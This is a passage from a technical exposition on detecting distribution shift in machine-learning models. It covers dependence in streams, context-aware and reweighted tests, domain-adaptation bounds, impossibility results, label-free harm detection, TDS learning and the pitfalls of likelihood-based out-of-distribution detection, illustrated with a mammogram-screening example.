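| Correlation between neighbours | Variance multiplied by | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65% |

Correlation raises the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that two unshifted windows differ by three standard errors, calculated by assuming independence, rises from 0.3% to 8%. By a rough approximation, the CUSUM designed for an average run length of 10,000 raises a false alarm every few hundred observations. Rank-based tests don't avoid the problem, because their guarantees also require every ordering of the unshifted data to be equally likely.

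An owner with a long record of unshifted data can correct for dependence most simply by estimating the variance of window averages directly from that record, instead of calculating it from single observations. At a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations, the window for the slow drift then has to grow from 262 to about 378 observations. The owner can also keep only every fifth observation, which reduces that correlation to 0.03 but discards 80% of the data. For a permutation test, the owner can shuffle whole blocks, such as days, that are long enough to be nearly independent of each other.

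Another option is to predict each observation from the one before and test the prediction errors, x_t − ρx_{t−1}. The errors are independent if the model of the dependence is right. In the standard example with a correlation of 0.5, their mean shifts by 0.25 and their variance is 0.75. Each observation then provides 0.042 nats of evidence instead of 0.125, so detection takes about three times as long.

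All of these corrections assume that the unshifted record shows how far the stream normally moves. At a correlation of 0.99, an average keeps the same direction for hundreds of observations before it returns to normal, which in a short record looks the same as the start of a lasting drift.

### Alarms on real streams

Real streams rarely come with a list of their change points, so Kifer and colleagues used simulated data. A popular alternative is to retrain a model after every alarm and compare detectors by the model's accuracy. This comparison can be misleading when successive labels are dependent. If a label is the same as the previous one 85% of the time, a model that repeats the last label is right 85% of the time. Frequent retraining on recent data pushes a model toward repeating the last label, so a detector that raises alarms at random could score well.

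Checking alarms against known events is more informative. Chu and Chen's *Sequential Change-point Detection for High-dimensional and non-Euclidean Data* adapts the generalized edge-count test to streams. The detector links each observation in a window of recent data to its nearest neighbours, splits the window at many possible change points, and raises an alarm when the largest test statistic exceeds a threshold. A formula sets the threshold for a chosen average run length, so the owner doesn't have to simulate data from an unknown P.

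The cancellation that affects the original edge count appeared again in simulations with 100 dimensions, a window of 200 observations and an average run length of 2,000. When only the mean shifted, the original version detected 67% of changes within 50 observations. When the standard deviation also fell by 22%, it detected only 48%, although the distributions were further apart. The generalized version detected 86% in the first case and 98% in the second.

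Chu and Chen then applied the detectors to taxi trips from New York's John F. Kennedy airport in 2015. They divided the city into a grid of 900 cells and counted the daily drop-offs in each. In the summer, the generalized version raised alarms from 3 to 5 July, while the original raised none. In the autumn, both raised alarms just after Thanksgiving, around Christmas and at the end of December, with several in a row for the same event.

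These alarms are plausible, but the holidays were known in advance. The detector's thresholds also assume independent days, although taxi traffic follows a weekly pattern. The Trendyol retail data, where several detectors flagged nearly every block of rows, posed a harder problem. In both cases, the owner would want to specify in advance which changes to ignore.

### Comparing like with like

A wildlife camera photographs owls at night and few or none by day. A batch of night images differs from a reference sample covering all 24 hours, so an ordinary test raises an alarm every night. The owner may still want an alarm if owls start to appear at noon. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a test in which the owner names a context, such as the time of day, whose distribution may change without raising an alarm. The test checks whether observations with the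 same context still have the same distribution.

1. Record a context for every reference and test observation, and set aside a quarter of the test contexts.
2. For each context set aside, compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the reference and test observations, giving most weight to those with similar contexts. Average the results.
3. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that an observation belongs to the test sample.
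4. Relabel every observation as "reference" or "test" at random with that probability, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this 100 times.
5. The p-value is the share of relabelled statistics that exceed the real one.

An ordinary permutation test would mix day and night labels, so the change of context would look like a shift. If the night images came mostly from the test sample, step 4 keeps most of them there.

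Cobb and Van Looveren tested this on data whose contexts were normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and whose observations were normally distributed around their contexts. They then reduced the standard deviation of the test contexts to 0.5 and changed nothing else. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap to measure how far the p-values were from the uniform distribution that a valid test produces. For 100 valid p-values, this gap usually lies between 0.05 and 0.15. It was 0.09 for the context-aware test and 0.96 for ordinary MMD, which flagged the permitted change as a shift.

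They also compared power on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using a model's predictions as the context. The classes formed six groups, and a shift replaced the kinds of object within some of those groups. Each sample had 1,024 images, and power is given here as AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Groups that shifted | Context-aware test | Ordinary MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
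| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The context-aware test works better than ordinary MMD when a shift affects only part of the data, because it doesn't dilute the comparison with pairs of images from unrelated groups. Ordinary MMD works as well once the shift is widespread.

The choice of context determines which shifts the test ignores. If a model is unreliable at night and the share of night images doubles, a test with time of day as its context does not flag the change, even though the number of errors grows. The reference sample must also cover every context that occurs in use. For example, a taxi company whose records include no earlier Thanksgiving has no data to compare the holiday with.

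### Adapting to mild shifts

Context-aware detection requires the owner to name the permitted changes. WATCH (Prinster and colleagues) permits any covariate shift it can correct by reweighting the reference sample. It needs labels because it scores each observation by how far the model's prediction was from the true value. It computes one conformal test martingale from the ranks of these scores and another from the inputs alone.

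When the wealth of the input monitor passes a threshold, WATCH starts to adapt. It uses a classifier to estimate the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) of the inputs, as DetectShift does, and weights each reference score in proportion to this ratio. If the inputs follow the standard example, a reference observation at 1 gets 1.6 times the weight of one at 0 and 2.7 times the weight of one at −1.

If the reweighted reference scores match the new ones, the bets stop winning and WATCH raises no alarm. Reweighting works only while the reference sample contains enough inputs like the new ones. When the mean of a normal distribution shifts by 0.5, 1,000 weighted reference observations are equivalent to about 780 unweighted ones. For a shift of 2 they are equivalent to about 18, and for a shift of 3 to less than one. An alarm from both monitors therefore suggests a covariate shift too severe to correct.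 If only the score monitor raises an alarm, concept shift is the more likely cause.

Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on an American survey of medical spending, with a mild covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 observations. The model's prediction ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and they still did after the shift. On average over 200 runs, the standard martingale nevertheless raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH did not react to slight brightening when over half of the images were unaltered. It reacted to stronger brightening but raised an alarm only at the strongest level, with 30% of the images unaltered.

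The table compares WATCH with a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often the model's ranges miss the true value. It shows the average number of observations each method took to detect harmful concept shifts. The first pair of columns shows results with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, and the second pair shows results with the average run length set to 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Tracking misses, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Tracking misses, run length |
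|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH's large advantage under the 1% limit mostly disappears when both methods control the average run length. The standard martingale detected these shifts about as fast as WATCH, so the weights help by preventing unnecessary alarms.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the estimated likelihood ratio is correct, so a poor estimate can cause an alarm after a harmless shift. After finding a counterexample with three observations, Prinster and colleagues corrected their general theorem to require that each new observation not depend on the order of earlier values. This excludes streams in which each value resembles the one just before it. The guarantee for covariate shift also assumes that the input distribution changes only once, so it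 doesn't cover inputs that keep drifting, even though WATCH updates its weights after every observation.

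## Test inputs without labels

WATCH needs labels, which a breast-screening service may not get for years. Until then, the service has only the new images. It can test whether they differ from the old ones, but it needs to know whether the model has become less accurate, and the images and the accuracy can each change without the other.

| | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs unchanged | A second month of images from the same scanner and population | Psychiatrists revise a diagnosis, so the same symptoms earn a different label |
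| Inputs changed | Objects on a turntable appear at new angles, as in the harmless shift that Rabanser and colleagues found | Handwritten digits move off-centre, and a network trained on centred digits misreads them |

A change in class proportions can raise a classifier's error a lot, raise it slightly or lower it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two classes of normally distributed points. When the class centres are four units apart and the share of the first class drops from 70% to 30%, the error of the best rule for the training data rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%. When the centres are two units apart and the rule is built for data with 25% in the first class, a rise to 75% doubles the error from 12.7% to 26.0%, while a fall to 10% lowers it to 8.7%. With enough data, a test on the inputs detects all three shifts.

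### When only the labels change

Suppose image brightness is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, both in training and in use. In training, an image shows cancer exactly when its brightness is above 0, and the model has learned this rule. In use, the dividing line moves to 0.5. The model is now wrong about every image with brightness between 0 and 0.5, which is 19% of all images.

No test on the inputs can detect a change in the labelling rule that leaves the input distribution unchanged. Any such test uses only the labelled training sample and the unlabelled test inputs, and the distribution of these data is the same whether or not the rule has changed. The test therefore raises an alarm equally often in the two cases, so its power equals its false-alarm rate. This holds even with a billion images, and even if the rule reversed completely and the model were wrong every time.

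This is why Maia Polo and colleagues need labelled test data to measure concept shift with DetectShift.

### One set of inputs, two error rates

Even when the inputs change, they don't determine the model's accuracy. The earlier model flags 90% of cancers and 20% of healthy cases, in a population where 10% have cancer. Suppose that images come in only two kinds, with and without a shadow, and that the model flags the ones with a shadow. If the share of flagged images later rises from 27% to 34%, the cause could be label shift, with cancer becoming twice as common. It could also be covariate shift, with shadows becoming more common but each kind of image carrying the same risk of cancer as before.

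| Per 1,000 women | Training | In use, after label shift | In use, after covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 340 | 340 |
| Flagged without cancer | 180 | 160 | 227 |
| Missed cancers | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Error rate | 19.0% | 18.0% | 23.6% |

The images are identical in the last two columns, but the error rate falls in one and rises in the other. The owner needs outside knowledge to choose between them, for example that cancer rarely becomes twice as common within a month. Kelly and colleagues relied on such knowledge when they adjusted the London threshold using only the recall rate.

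### A bound with one unobservable term

How much worse can a model get? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that separates what unlabelled inputs can reveal from what they can't. Let H be the collection of models that the owner might have trained, such as all rules that flag an image above some brightness. For every model h in H,

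$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the error rate on data from P, which the owner can measure on held-out training data. The second is a discrepancy between the inputs. It is the distance of Kifer and colleagues, with one choice of sets: the regions where two models in H disagree. For brightness cutoffs, these regions are ranges of brightness, and half the distance is the largest difference between the shares of P and Q in any range. The last term is

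$$\lambda = \min_{g\in H}\left[\mathrm{err}_P(g) + \mathrm{err}_Q(g)\right],$$

the smallest total of training error and test error that any single model in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the model g that attains this minimum:

1. On test data, h is wrong at most as often as g is wrong plus as often as h and g disagree.
2. They disagree on test inputs at most ½d more often than on training inputs, by the definition of d.
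3. On training inputs, they disagree at most as often as h is wrong plus as often as g is wrong.

Adding these up leaves the training error of h, ½d, and the two errors of g, which are λ.

In the standard example, half the distance is 0.197. Suppose the true dividing line is 0 in both training and use, and the model has learned it perfectly. Then λ is zero, and the bound is 19.7% although the model makes no mistakes. If the labels reverse in use, the model is wrong every time. The best joint model then never flags anything and is wrong on 50% of the training images and 31% of the test images, so λ is 0.81 and the bound is 1.01. The owner can't observe any difference between the two cases, so without λ the bound would still be 19.7% in the second, where the model's error is 100%.

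The owner must also estimate the distance from samples. With 1,000 unlabelled images from each distribution, the formula's allowance for chance at 95% confidence is 0.55, even for models that apply a single cutoff. With 100,000 images from each, the allowance drops to 0.07, but more complicated models need a larger one. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting an error rate.

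### Why no algorithm can do without λ

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid the bound's unobservable term. They examined which assumptions guarantee a good model for the test distribution when the learner has labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs.

Their construction also applies to scanners. Suppose the old scanner records brightness only as odd numbers from 1 to 99, and the new one only as even numbers from 2 to 100, with each value equally common. Within any range of brightness, the shares of old and new images differ by at most two percentage points, so the discrepancy is tiny. All the old images come from healthy women. The new images may also all come from healthy women, or they may all show cancer.

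The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever model it produces, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so the model is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The cases differ in λ, which is 0 in the first and 0.98 in the second.

The covariate shift assumption holds in both cases because no brightness value occurs on both scanners to contradict it. The example is artificial, but two mammograms practically never match pixel for pixel either. The assumption therefore does little to constrain the labels unless the owner also assumes that similar images have similar labels.

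A second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ aren't enough without a small discrepancy. Its examples also cast doubt on reweighting, the remedy that WATCH and many other methods use. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each model classifies inputs below a cutoff as positive and the rest as negative. The training labels are positive below 0.7, negative from 0.7 to 0.9, and positive again above 0.9. The best cutoff for the training data is 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of it. All the test inputs lie above 0.9.

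If the labels there are still positive, the model with a cutoff of 0.7 is always wrong in use. Giving more weight to training inputs above 0.9 moves the cutoff to 1, and the model is always right. If the labels there have become negative, the original model is always right and the reweighted one always wrong. The learner sees the same data either way. (The formal proof uses the odd and even points again, so that covariate shift holds in both cases.)

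A small discrepancy and a small λ are sufficient together. The owner can estimate the discrepancy, but estimating λ requires labelled test data. If a radiologist reads images from both scanners well, that is evidence that some rule works for both, but the rule may not belong to H.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Every method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled inputs must therefore assume something about the shift. A simple and popular one is Average Thresholded Confidence, from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*:

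1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out training data.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those data exceeds.
3. Report the share of test inputs above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

If the model is right about 900 of 1,000 held-out images, the threshold is set so that its confidence is above the threshold on 900 of them. If its confidence is above the threshold on 820 of 1,000 new images, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The method assumes that the share of images above the threshold still matches the model's accuracy on the new data. In benchmarks that included corrupted photographs and newly collected test sets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It did worst when the test images showed new subtypes of familiar classes, such as dog breeds absent from training.

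Garg and colleagues also prove an impossibility result. Without assumptions about the shift, the owner can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the data determine how labels depend on inputs during use. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best model for the test distribution. In the example of the moving dividing line, the inputs stay the same, so the model's confidence does too. Their method's estimate therefore stays at 100% while the accuracy drops to 81%.

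Measures of discrepancy that take the model into account have the same limit. *Revealing Distribution Discrepancy by Sampling Transfer in Unlabeled Data* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a model's expected error differs between training and use. The paper concedes that the change in the relation between inputs and labels cannot be estimated without further assumptions, and replaces it with a correction computed from the inputs. If the inputs have not changed, the ideal correction is 1 and the measured discrepancy is zero, whatever has happened to the labels. The method scored 100% at separating one class of CIFAR-10 photographs from the other nine, but so did a simple comparison of the model's confidence. The inputs in that trial change obviously, so it doesn't test the harder case in which only the labels change.

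A strong assumption can make detection much easier. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) monitors an unlabelled stream, assuming that only the class frequencies change. Under this assumption, the inputs carry information about the labels, as in the second column of the screening table. If the assumption is wrong, the third column may apply instead.

### Tracking the error when labels arrive

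With labels, the owner can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas use held-out labelled data to compute an upper limit on a model's error rate on the training distribution. They also compute a lower limit on its error rate on the test data, which they update as labels arrive and which remains valid however often the owner checks it. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below alpha.

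This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, and for a distribution that keeps drifting, as long as the observations are independent. In the drifting case, the test checks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good period can delay the alarm. Uncertainty about the original error rate also somewhat reduces the test's power. In a simulation with 1,000 held-out observations, the upper limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error.

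The method distinguishes between shifts that look equally serious. The researchers tested motion blur, zigzag lines and displacement on handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only displacement was consistently harmful, although it arguably disturbs a human reader the least. They also added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how often a model's set of candidate labels contained the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently lowered this rate by more than the tolerated five percentage points.

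Labels may arrive in delayed batches, but they need to represent the cases that the owner cares about. A cancer screening service learns the outcomes for recalled women first, because they have further tests. The cancers that screening missed are among the women who were not recalled, so an error rate based on the early labels would omit those cancers.

### Detecting harm without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts this test to streams without labels. A second model is trained to predict the first model's error from the input alone. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the groups on which the first does badly. For example, a network trained on photographs of celebrities did poorly on men with blond hair, and a second network could learn to recognise such photographs.

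The predicted errors are usually too inaccurate to replace the real ones, so the method uses them only to sort inputs into two groups:

1. On labelled reference data, choose a cutoff above which a real error counts as high.
2. Choose a second cutoff, for the predicted error, so that the inputs above it include as many high errors as possible and at most 20% false flags.
3. In use, count the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the second cutoff.
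4. Subtract the share of false flags found in the reference data and a margin for chance. Raise the alarm if the result exceeds the reference share of correct flags by more than a margin and a tolerance.

Suppose the second model flags 100 of 1,000 reference images as having high error, and 80 of those flags are correct. If it flags 180 of every 1,000 images in use, and 20 of those flags are again false, then 160 are correct, twice as many as in the reference set.

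The false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags are no more frequent in use than in the reference data, which the owner can't check without labels. This assumption fails if the number of flags rises while one in five is still false. In the example, 36 of the 180 flags would then be false, and the true number of high errors would be 144. Errors would have increased, but the flags could overstate the increase enough to trigger the alarm when the real increase was within the tolerance. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold exactly and report that realistic shifts violated it only slightly.

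They compared the method with a simpler one that feeds the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. They created artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, by removing most of one subgroup from the training data and then gradually bringing it back in the stream. For natural shifts, they used US census data. They took models that predicted income in one state in 2014 and ran them on data from other states and years.

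| Shifts | Method | Harmful shifts detected | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Sorting into two groups | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial | Predicted errors used directly | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Sorting into two groups | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census | Predicted errors used directly | 1% | 19% |

In the artificial trials, a shift counted as harmful if the same method would have raised an alarm with the true errors, so the 83% measures agreement with a labelled test. These trials also favour the method, because the harm came from a visible group of inputs. The method's guarantee covers only false alarms, and the method missed more than half of the harmful census shifts. One reason may be that the relation between a person's characteristics and income can differ from state to state. When only that relation changes, the flags don't change and the method has no power to detect the harm.

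### Learners that may refuse

A learner can have stronger guarantees if it is allowed to abstain on some inputs. Suppose that a single unknown brightness cutoff determines the label, and that the cutoff is the same in training and use. Among 1,000 training images, the brightest healthy one has a value of −0.002 and the darkest cancer a value of 0.003. The true cutoff lies in this gap, so the learner can label every image outside the gap with certainty and abstain on those inside it. The owner can count the new images that fall in the gap without knowing their labels.

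In the standard example, the gap contains about 0.2% of the training distribution and slightly less of the test distribution. Any cutoff in the gap will therefore be right at least 99.8% of the time on test data, even though a two-sample test would detect the shift. If a new scanner instead put half of its images into the gap, the owner would not know how to label them.

In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner produces a classifier and a region in which to trust it, and abstains on any input outside that region. The classifier must make few mistakes on test inputs inside the region, and few training inputs may fall outside it. In the example, the learner would abstain on the images in the gap and label the rest. The guarantee doesn't limit how many test images the learner abstains on, so it can abstain on all of them if the new scanner is different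 enough.

Testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, accepts or rejects the test sample as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require two things of the learner, each with high probability:

- If it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the test distribution.
- If the inputs have the same distribution in training and use, it accepts.

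The learner is allowed to reject any other test sample. The first guarantee holds for every distribution of test inputs, provided that a single rule from a known class correctly labels both the training and test data.

Without that condition, the promised error becomes a constant multiple of λ plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid some dependence on λ. This is because a pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so the learner must accept under the second promise and may return a classifier that is wrong on every test input. The guarantee still holds in that case only because λ is large, and the owner can't observe λ.

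#### What can be computed in reasonable time

TDS learning is attractive for its speed. Estimating the discrepancy in the 2010 bound takes few samples, but every known algorithm for it takes exponential time, even for halfspaces (rules that flag an input when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a cutoff). PQ learning is equivalent to distribution-free reliable learning, which researchers believe takes more than polynomial time even for simple rules of the form "flag if A and B and C". Any efficient PQ learner would also provide an efficient TDS learner, but efficient TDS learning is sometimes possible where no efficient PQ learner is known.

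Klivans and colleagues give algorithms for several classes of functions when the training inputs follow a known, convenient distribution. The number of features is d, and the permitted error is ε.

| Rules | Training inputs | One rule must fit all labels? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, a family that includes the normal | No | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
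| All halfspaces | Standard normal | Yes | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Standard normal, or random ±1 features | No | d to a power of about 1/ε² |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Random ±1 features | No | d to a power of order log(s/ε) |

Most of the algorithms use moment matching. The learner compares the training and test averages of the features, their squares, their products and so on up to some degree k, and rejects the test sample if any differ too much. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, a polynomial that is close to the right answer on the training data stays close on the test data.

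Given enough data, moment matching would reject the standard example because the mean has moved, while the gap method accepts it. Both satisfy the definition, but the gap method is more useful to an owner who wants to ignore harmless shifts. It extends efficiently to halfspaces through the origin in many dimensions. For general halfspaces, the gap method alone would need exponentially many samples, because a rule that flags almost nothing leaves too few positive examples to locate its boundary. Klivans and colleagues solve this by using moment matching for such lopsided rules, to check that they remain lopsided in use.

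For some classes, TDS learning takes much longer than ordinary learning. For convex sets with normal inputs, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √d, while every TDS learner needs time that grows like 2 to a power proportional to d. The same is true of monotone rules on ±1 features, where switching a feature on can never turn a positive label negative. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) continues the search for faster algorithms and treats matching the speed of ordinary learning as the best possible outcome. Mammogram pixels are neither normal nor random ±1 values, so a hospital cannot yet get such a certificate for a network that reads them.

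## Why no test works from the training sample alone

Even a learner that is allowed to reject a test sample needs one to examine. A hospital waiting for a new scanner has only its archive of past images. No method can tell from that archive alone whether the new scanner's images will differ, and the proof takes a few lines.

Let D be the training sample, and let A be the set of training samples on which a detector raises the alarm. (If the detector also uses random numbers, count them as part of D.) The observations in D come from P whether or not Q equals P, so

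$$\Pr(D \in A \text{ when } Q \neq P) = \Pr(D \in A \text{ when } Q = P).$$

The left side is the test's power, and the right side is its false-alarm rate. If the owner limits false alarms to 5%, the test therefore has at most 5% power against every Q, however far Q is from P.

A larger archive doesn't help, and neither does a better algorithm, which only changes A. Computing a divergence doesn't help either, because KL(Q||P) depends on the test density q(x), which the owner can only replace with a guess or a function of the training sample D. The same argument applies to a change that affects only the labels, except that here the test inputs are missing too.

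### From no test data to an endless stream

Suppose the owner knows both P and Q in the standard example. At a given alpha, no test has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Here that is the same as the earlier one-sided 5% test on the average, so the power of that test with m observations is the best possible:

$$\Phi\left(0.5\sqrt{m} - 1.645\right).$$

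With m = 0 this is exactly 5%, as the proof requires, and it rises to 97% with 50 observations.

Kuang and Xia prove a mirror result for an owner with unlimited test data who knows P only through n training observations. It applies to every test whose false-alarm guarantee holds for all distributions, including their own predictive rank martingale. Their argument compares two situations:

1. In the first, the archive comes from P and the stream from Q. The test should raise an alarm.
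2. In the second, the archive and the stream both come from Q. Nothing has shifted, so the test may raise an alarm with probability at most alpha.
3. The stream has the same distribution in both situations, so only the n archived observations can help to tell them apart.
4. The power in the first situation therefore cannot exceed that of the best test for deciding whether n observations came from P or from Q.

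In the standard example, this ceiling is the formula above with n in place of m, which gives 47% for 10 training observations, 72% for 20 and 97% for 50. The ceiling remains even if the stream never ends, because an endless stream reveals Q completely but adds nothing to what the owner knows about P. The CUSUM has no such ceiling because its owner knows P.

Between these extremes, an owner who knows that both variances are 1 can compare the two averages. The power of a one-sided test is then

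$$\Phi\left(0.5\sqrt{\frac{nm}{n+m}} - 1.645\right).$$

| Training observations | No test data | 1 test observation | 10 | 50 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 12% | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| 20 | 5% | 12% | 36% | 60% | 72% |
| 50 | 5% | 13% | 42% | 80% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 13% | 47% | 97% | 100% |

The ceiling rarely matters when the training sample and the shift are both large. With 1,000 training observations, it is practically 100% in the standard example, where the mean shifts by 0.5. If the mean shifts by 0.05 instead, the ceiling for the same sample is only 47%.

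### A guarantee for one particular archive

A false-alarm rate of 5% is normally an average over all the archives that the owner might have collected. A hospital has one archive and might prefer a guarantee for that one. Kuang and Xia prove that such a guarantee is useless if it must hold for every P and every archive that P can produce, because any test that meets it raises an alarm with probability at most alpha, the allowed false-alarm rate, on every stream, shifted or not.

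Suppose a hospital has ten archived images and the stream comes from Q. A training distribution that is 99.9% Q and 0.1% an equal mixture of those ten images could have produced exactly this archive. The probability is tiny, but the guarantee still covers that distribution, so the test must have less than a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a stream from it. About 90% of the time, the first 100 observations of that stream all come from Q, so the test can hardly behave differently on a stream from Q alone. For any fixed number of observations, the remaining difference can be made as small as desired by increasing Q's share of the mixture.

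The conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues escapes this theorem because its guarantee excludes a small share of unlucky archives.

### Three ways around the proof

The impossibility proof has one premise, that the distribution of the training sample does not depend on whether Q equals P.

An owner might try to create test data by splitting the archive in half and running a two-sample test on the halves. Both halves come from P, so a valid test raises an alarm 5% of the time, regardless of how the new scanner behaves. An alarm still suggests that the archive is not one i.i.d. sample. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the official training and test sets of MNIST. Splitting by hospital would show how much the hospitals differ, but to conclude anything about the new scanner, the owner has to assume that it will differ from the old scanners by about as much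 as they differ from each other.

Dated training data can show a past trend but not whether it will continue. Suppose an archive holds 100 images from each of 12 months, and the mean brightness rises by 0.05 a month. A straight line fits this slope with a standard error of about 0.008, so the trend is clear. Ten months after the archive's midpoint, the line predicts a mean 0.5 above the archive's average, give or take 0.16. But an engineer may recalibrate the scanner the day after the archive ends and bring the brightness back to that average. The archive and the forecast would be the same whether or not this happened, so the owner can't use the archive to check that the trend will continue. Similarly, no trend in the old data behind the London screening thresholds could have revealed the machines that arrived later.

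The remaining option is a prior, the probabilities that the owner assigns to possible shifts before seeing the data. Suppose the owner believes there is a 30% chance of a shift, whatever P is. The archive is equally probable with or without a shift, so Bayes' rule leaves the estimate at 30%, which comes entirely from the prior.

The archive can change the estimated probability of a shift only if the prior links P to that probability. Suppose half of all hospitals have an old scanner that produces dim images, and that within a year hospitals replace 40% of old scanners and 5% of newer ones. An owner with a dim archive should then raise the probability of a replacement from 22.5% to 40%. Across all hospitals, an alarm for every dim archive would catch 89% of the replacements and raise false alarms in 39% of the hospitals that keep their scanner. This is better than random alarms because it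 uses the replacement rates, which come from other hospitals' records. Among hospitals with dim archives, the alarm always sounds, so its power still equals its false-alarm rate, at 100%.

### Low likelihood as a warning sign

The owner can also prepare a detector now and apply it to each new image when it arrives. This is out-of-distribution detection, which uses one test observation, so the proof no longer applies. But the owner must decide which inputs count as odd before seeing any from Q. A natural choice, which Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994, is to fit a model of the density p(x) to the training inputs and flag any input whose density is low.

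This choice detects some shifts better than others. In the standard example, the 5% of inputs with the lowest density are those above 1.96 or below −1.96. The rule flags 7.9% of the inputs from Q, while the best test for this shift flags 13%. If the new scanner instead halves the spread of the brightness values, the rule flags only about one input in 11,000, because the shifted inputs are concentrated near the middle, where the training density is highest.

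Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the same reversal in image models. They trained a network called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it pictures of house numbers from SVHN. Glow converts images into simple noise by reversible steps, so it provides an exact density. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

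| Training data | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of scores for house numbers is shifted upwards, so a few outliers don't explain the gap. The effect also appeared in two other types of model and in models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, and it persisted throughout training. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

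Glow computes an image's density by multiplying the density of the resulting noise by a volume factor, which measures how much the network stretches space around the image. The noise density was slightly higher for the photographs, as it should be, but the volume factor outweighed this difference. The reversal persisted even when Nalisnick and colleagues restricted the network so that the volume factor was the same for every image. For such networks, they could explain the gap by the mean and variance of the two collections and the curvature of the model. This resembles the case of the scanner that halves the spread. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the effect occurs particularly when the foreign data are simpler than the training data.

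### The density depends on the scale of measurement

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that a better model cannot fully solve the problem. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when one part of the scale is stretched and another compressed. Reversible rescaling neither adds nor removes information, but it changes which inputs have a low density.

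The table shows this for the standard example. In each row the owner knows P perfectly and flags the 5% of inputs with the lowest density. The rows differ only in how the owner records brightness.

| Recorded as | Inputs flagged | Mean rises by 0.5 | Mean falls by 0.5 | Spread halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0.009% |
| e to the power x | x above 1.65 or below −3.65 | 13% | 1.7% | 0.05% |
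| Share of P at or below x | any 5%, at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the density is 1 everywhere, so there is no low-density region to flag.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of scale can give the inputs almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an odd one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They also construct an image of mostly near-black pixels, with a few white ones and even fewer of a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but a rule that flags low density would flag only the dark grey ones. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer than the near-black ones and occupy a region of colour space a thousand times smaller, so the two have the same density.

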